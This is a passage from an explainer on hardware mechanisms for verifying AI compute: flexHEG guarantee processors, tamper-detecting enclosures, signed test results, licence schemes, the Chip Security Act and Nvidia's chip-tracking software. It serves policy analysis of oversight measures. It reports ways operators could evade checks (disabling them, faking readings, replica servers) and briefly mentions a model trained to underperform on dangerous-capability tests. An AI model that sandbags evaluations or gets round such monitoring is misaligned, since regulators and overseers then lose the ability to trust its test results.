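Even that test wouldn't catch the traffic-sign Trojan if the checker used the Trojan's replacement weights, because the accelerator multiplies those weights correctly. The checker needs its own copy of the original weights. To catch it, screening and duplicate runs would both need an input with the patch, and duplicate runs would also need a second chip without the Trojan.

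All of these checks run on the operator's machines, so an operator that wanted to deceive an inspector could switch them off or report false results. If a spot check caught the operator serving a different model, it could also blame a faulty chip. The inspector could test that excuse by asking for the chip and repeating the same calculation on it. But some of ByteDance's faulty GPUs made an error in only about one of every 100 million repetitions, so a correct result wouldn't prove that the operator had lied.

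## The proposal for a guarantee processor on every AI chip

Running such checks on a separate processor, sealed in with the AI chip, would make it much harder for an operator to switch them off or falsify their results. David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, came up with such a design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG). The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) sets two main requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass the checks, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. Rule-makers should also be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

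Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a report for ARIA, a British government research agency. They want the device to do the job of an inspector whom rival states all trust, because such an inspector would be extremely hard to find. The device could just let owners prove claims about their chips, or it could also block computations that break a rule.

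### What the guarantee processor sees

The enclosure holds the AI chip, all its memory and a small guarantee processor. In the most robust version described in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the guarantee processor controls an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions can reach the AI chip. The guarantee processor can read this traffic, stop it, or encrypt what leaves so that only approved devices can decrypt it. Attacks like TEE.fail would first have to get through the enclosure.

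The guarantee processor could draw on several kinds of data.

| Data | What it could show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of memory | the model's weights and structure | an operator may be able to fake readings that pass through other components |
| Instructions | what the AI chip was told to do | useful only if the chip obeys them |
| Network traffic | which chips work together and what they exchange | doesn't show the work inside each chip |
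| Performance counters | the number of operations | the AI chip does the counting |
| Power consumption | the rough type of work | imprecise, but hard to fake without altering the hardware |

The guarantee processor can also redo a random sample of the AI chip's calculations. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about as much computing power as one of the 192 main processing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to recheck about 0.5% of the work. About 300 random checks would probably expose an AI chip that falsified 1% of its results, but a Trojan that changed one result per answer would go undetected in about 99.5% of answers. Freivalds' test could check whole matrix products, but the guarantee processor would have to read both input matrices and their product, and allow for rounding.

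### From a question to a signed answer

Suppose a regulator has 1,000 secret test questions about making weapons, and a model passes if it refuses to answer at least 990 of them. The developer wants to keep the weights secret. With the parts in the design, the test could go as follows:

1. The regulator sends the encrypted questions, a grading program, the model's hash and a fresh random number.
2. The developer loads the model. The guarantee processor hashes the weights as they pass through the interlock and compares the result with the regulator's hash.
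3. The developer's software declares each operation as the AI chip performs it, such as multiplying one block of numbers by another. The declarations form a compute graph, a record of how each result came from earlier ones.
4. The guarantee processor recomputes a random sample of these operations and compares the results.
5. It runs the grading program on the model's answers and deletes the questions.
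6. It signs a statement with the hashes of the model and the test, the word "passed", the random number and the version of its own firmware.
7. The regulator checks the signature, the key certificate and the firmware version.

This resembles the attested audit that Schnabl and colleagues built, with an enclosure and spot checks added. The regulator learns that a particular model passed a particular test, but the developer may have trained the model to do badly on tests of dangerous skills. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. The device might be able to show that no such training took place, but it would be hard to do so without revealing the developer's training methods.

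Claims about training involve many chips. Petrie and Aarne work out in detail how to verify one such claim, the total number of operations that went into a model. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If each chip passed on a single total, B would report 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 to get 5,000, counting its own work twice. Each chip therefore keeps a separate entry for every chip whose work has reached it, and updates an entry only if the new value is higher. A then has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A developer could still hide the results of an earlier training run in data brought in from outside, so the device also has to either delay such data or log it until an auditor has explained it.

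### Checking a proof certificate before running a model

The flexHEG papers concentrate on tests and on measurable quantities such as total computation, but the same device could refuse to run a model that has no valid proof certificate. This would make it a version of Tegmark and Omohundro's provably compliant hardware. It would rely on what Petrie and Aarne call a static declaration, in which the developer describes the entire computation in advance. For the infusion pump's network, the guarantee processor would make four checks before letting the model through the interlock:

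- The proof checker accepts the certificate.
- The specification is on a list of approved ones.
- The hash of the weights matches the certificate.
- The declared operations, including their number formats and order, are the ones in the proof.

While the model runs, the guarantee processor would check that the AI chip does what the developer declared. It could keep a list of the certificates it has accepted to avoid rechecking them, since checking one can take minutes even for a small model that recognizes digits.

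A static declaration works for a network that performs the same operations on every input, but not for a mixture-of-experts model, which chooses different parts of the network for different tokens. Petrie and Aarne also mention the general limits on deciding what a program will do, but these limits matter less when the device only has to check a proof.

### Meshes, sensors and erased keys

The signed statement can't be trusted if the owner can open the enclosure and steal the signing key. Many enclosures therefore contain a mesh, a long, thin conductor that runs back and forth through the walls. A circuit inside constantly measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance. If neighbouring lines are 0.2 mm apart, for example, a drill 0.5 mm wide can't get through without cutting one, which changes the measurement. Another method fills the enclosure with radio waves and detects changes in how they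 reflect, although Petrie and Aarne note that tests of one prototype had used only metal probes. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, and unusual voltages or temperatures.

When a sensor detects an intrusion, zeroisation leaves the device unable to sign any more statements. Any model stored in encrypted form also becomes unreadable, even though the device has erased only a few bytes. But the owner could still run the AI chip without the guarantee processor, so a device that enforces rules has to destroy the chip too. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

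- Capacitors send a surge of voltage through the chip. Manufacturers could add them to existing designs.
- Antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage permanently connects, scramble the chip's circuits. Designers have to build them into the chip.
- Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot for an instant, melts part of the chip. This is the most experimental option.

The sensors need a battery, because an attacker could otherwise unplug the device before tampering with it. The 2024 memo suggests a circuit that holds back the nanothermite only while it has power, so that a flat battery would destroy the chip. This would stop an attacker from disabling the sensors by draining the battery, but false alarms would also destroy chips. If one enclosure in 1,000 responded to a false alarm each year, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year.

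A mesh can also work without a battery if the device derives its key from the mesh's electrical properties, as in a physical unclonable function. Damaging the mesh then destroys the key. But deriving a key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running device.

Banks and other organisations have long kept cryptographic keys in protected modules. The US standard FIPS 140 rates such modules on four levels, and the highest requires an enclosure that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four products, made by IBM and Private Machines, had that rating. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM module. Outsiders can't easily judge how strong the modules' defences are because the makers publish little about them.

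Payment terminals, which are cheaper and far more common, have a worse record of resisting tampering. In 2008, the Cambridge researchers Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson tapped card data in an approved terminal by inserting a bent paperclip through a compartment that its tamper sensors didn't cover.

### Protecting a hot, fast chip

Cryptographic modules handle little data and give off little heat, but Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. If the protective layer is between the chip and its cooling plate, it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the plate is inside the enclosure, air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air holes with metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a probe. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

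The amount of data is also a problem. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 GB per second with its memory, 900 GB with neighbouring GPUs and 128 GB with the wider network. By Petrie and Aarne's rough estimate, encrypting these streams would take computation equal to about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's capacity. They therefore consider the network card the most promising place for outsiders to add a guarantee processor. But a network card handles only the data that passes between servers, and would have to read the GPU's memory by a less trustworthy route.

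Putting many chips in one enclosure reduces the traffic that needs encryption, but makes repairs harder. At the failure rate Meta reported for its Llama 3 training, an enclosure with 72 GPUs would have a hardware failure about every 26 days. Not all failures would require opening the enclosure, and manufacturers could include spare GPUs. Spares would work better in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks than in Google's TPU grids, where one failed chip disrupts the connections between others.

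Petrie and Aarne say experiments are still needed to find out how often sealed chips would need maintenance, exactly when a chip changes its memory as it runs, and how hard it would be to fake the memory readings. They estimate that each chip would produce 10 KB of declarations per second, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce 1 GB per second, too much for each guarantee processor to store. The chips would have to share the work of checking the declarations, and nobody has yet developed a general way to do this.

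### When neither side trusts the other

The owner of a flexHEG may fear that it contains a backdoor or a remote off switch, as China's regulator feared the H20 chip did. The verifier may fear that the owner will tamper with the device, and both may distrust its manufacturer.

Petrie and colleagues would make the guarantee processor's design public, which is possible because it needn't contain the AI chip's trade secrets. Owners could then look for backdoors, and researchers could formally verify the design, as they did with the light switch's processor. Inspectors from each side would choose finished samples at random and compare them with the design. If a guarantee processor occupied 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's area, or about 8.5 mm², one microscope could image it in about two weeks at the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved on their 28 nm chip. It would probably take longer because the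 Blackwell chip has smaller features, but imaging an entire H100 would take years even at that speed.

Other options reduce the need to trust one factory. If the guarantee processor were built on an FPGA, auditors could read its configuration file and apply the checks from proof-carrying hardware to it. Alternatively, three processors from different manufacturers could run the same program and take a majority vote, so two manufacturers would have to collude to falsify a result. If the AI chip instead stopped whenever the processors disagreed, one dishonest manufacturer could shut it down.

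All parties would also monitor the production of enclosures and guarantee processors. Each party could publish its own list of the genuine devices' public keys, and anyone could compare the lists. The 2024 memo excluded factory and shipping security, so this part of the plan is less developed than the device.

Petrie and colleagues address the fear of a remote off switch by keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that no message can trigger the response. The owner can also read the rules, and a new rule takes effect only if enough of the agreed parties sign it.

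An owner could still refuse to install a new rule, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips stop working unless they regularly receive a licence. Suppose each rule and each licence needs signatures from three of five states. Two states can't impose a rule on the others, but any three can shut down every chip by refusing to sign licences. Requiring four signatures would make rules harder to impose, but would let any two states shut down the chips. Although the open design rules out a hidden off switch, the owner has to knowingly accept the licences as an off switch.

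One remedy is a slower mode of operation that no one can revoke, but then nobody could force the owners to fix any security flaw in it. A device that only signs claims avoids this dilemma because it doesn't need licences. Each claim includes the version of the rules the device used, so the verifier can reject claims made under an old version.

### Objections and replies

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed flexHEG-like mechanisms in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, after a workshop with researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They conclude that the mechanisms would have to resist well-resourced attackers, possibly including states. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures and that the cost per device is hard to estimate, but they argue that an owner who tampered with many devices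 would probably get caught. This argument supports rules better than signed claims, because an owner who wants to escape a limit on computation has to break into every chip it wants to use beyond the limit, whereas one stolen key can sign false statements about many chips.

O'Gara and colleagues also raise concerns about cost and disruption. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that extra costs become a significant burden at 1 to 2%, or at 5% if regulations require the device. Encrypting network traffic might fit within the lower limit, but encrypting all memory traffic would not. The enclosure, its cooling and the lost opportunities for repair would add further costs, which are much less certain.

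Time may be a harder obstacle. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs in large data centres by 2027. They estimate that if a manufacturer builds the device into its chips, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work until the new chips have replaced the old ones in frontier AI. They say a modified network card or new firmware might take only two to four years if it fits easily into existing systems. Even so, a project that started in late 2026 would finish between late 2028 and late 2030. Software with attestation could be used in the meantime, but it would have the weaknesses that TEE.fail and DDRop exposed.

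The objection about power has the weakest technical answer. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use such mechanisms for surveillance or to suppress legitimate activities. Petrie and colleagues reply that the device checks data locally and reveals only a conclusion, and that several states could share control of the rules. Local checking protects the owner's secrets, but whoever holds enough signing keys can still limit what everyone else computes. The two groups also disagree about who should hold the keys. O'Gara and colleagues want rules "agreed by democratic nations", which would do little to reassure a Chinese owner, while Petrie and colleagues allow for anything from the owner alone to a group of rival states.

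### Where the proposal stands in late 2026

The 2024 memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, which measures a chip's power consumption from outside, but nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated the complete design. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an independent project would cost between $10 million and $100 million. Their figures for the separate parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining them. IFP proposes a three-year programme of about $30 million for a prototype that works in realistic conditions, and argues that the industry wouldn't build one in time on its own. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends working on simpler measures in parallel, such as licences that chips can check offline.

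American lawmakers have concentrated on the narrower problem of smuggling. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to keep advanced AI chips out of China. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a version that didn't require location tracking or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition of this mechanism, which includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and even periodic on-site audits.

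On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the talks. Congress hadn't yet released the final text, which both chambers still had to pass and the president had to sign. The Act was likely to become law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

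In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

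Nvidia already has software that does part of the job. The software, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, and by November Nvidia reportedly required it for new official cloud partners in Southeast Asia. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all non-American neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia gave no starting date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

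Fleet Intelligence is an open-source program that customers install on their servers. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it reads data from the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia, but can't disable a chip. Nvidia's method for locating chips uses message travel times. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if a server gets a reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a message, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can make it seem closer only by getting another machine to answer in its place.

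| | Fleet Intelligence | Chip Security Act (March 2026 version) | flexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it should establish | where a chip is and whether it is genuine | whether someone has diverted a chip to a forbidden country | what a chip computes and whether the rules allow it |
| How | software on the customer's server | any of several measures, including audits | a separate processor in a sealed enclosure |
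| Can it stop the chip? | no | not required | optional |
| Protection from physical tampering | whatever the chip already has | not required | central to the design |
| Status | in use | not yet law | on paper, with a partial prototype |

Rehman objects that periodic audits give owners time to move chips before the auditors arrive, and argues for random or short-notice inspections. Even those can fail if nobody checks the hardware. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes a case in which American prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors. On Blackwell and newer GPUs, the Fleet Intelligence software could help expose a replica because it requests a cryptographic signature that a dummy chip can't produce. But a genuine chip in the right country would pass this check whatever model it was running.
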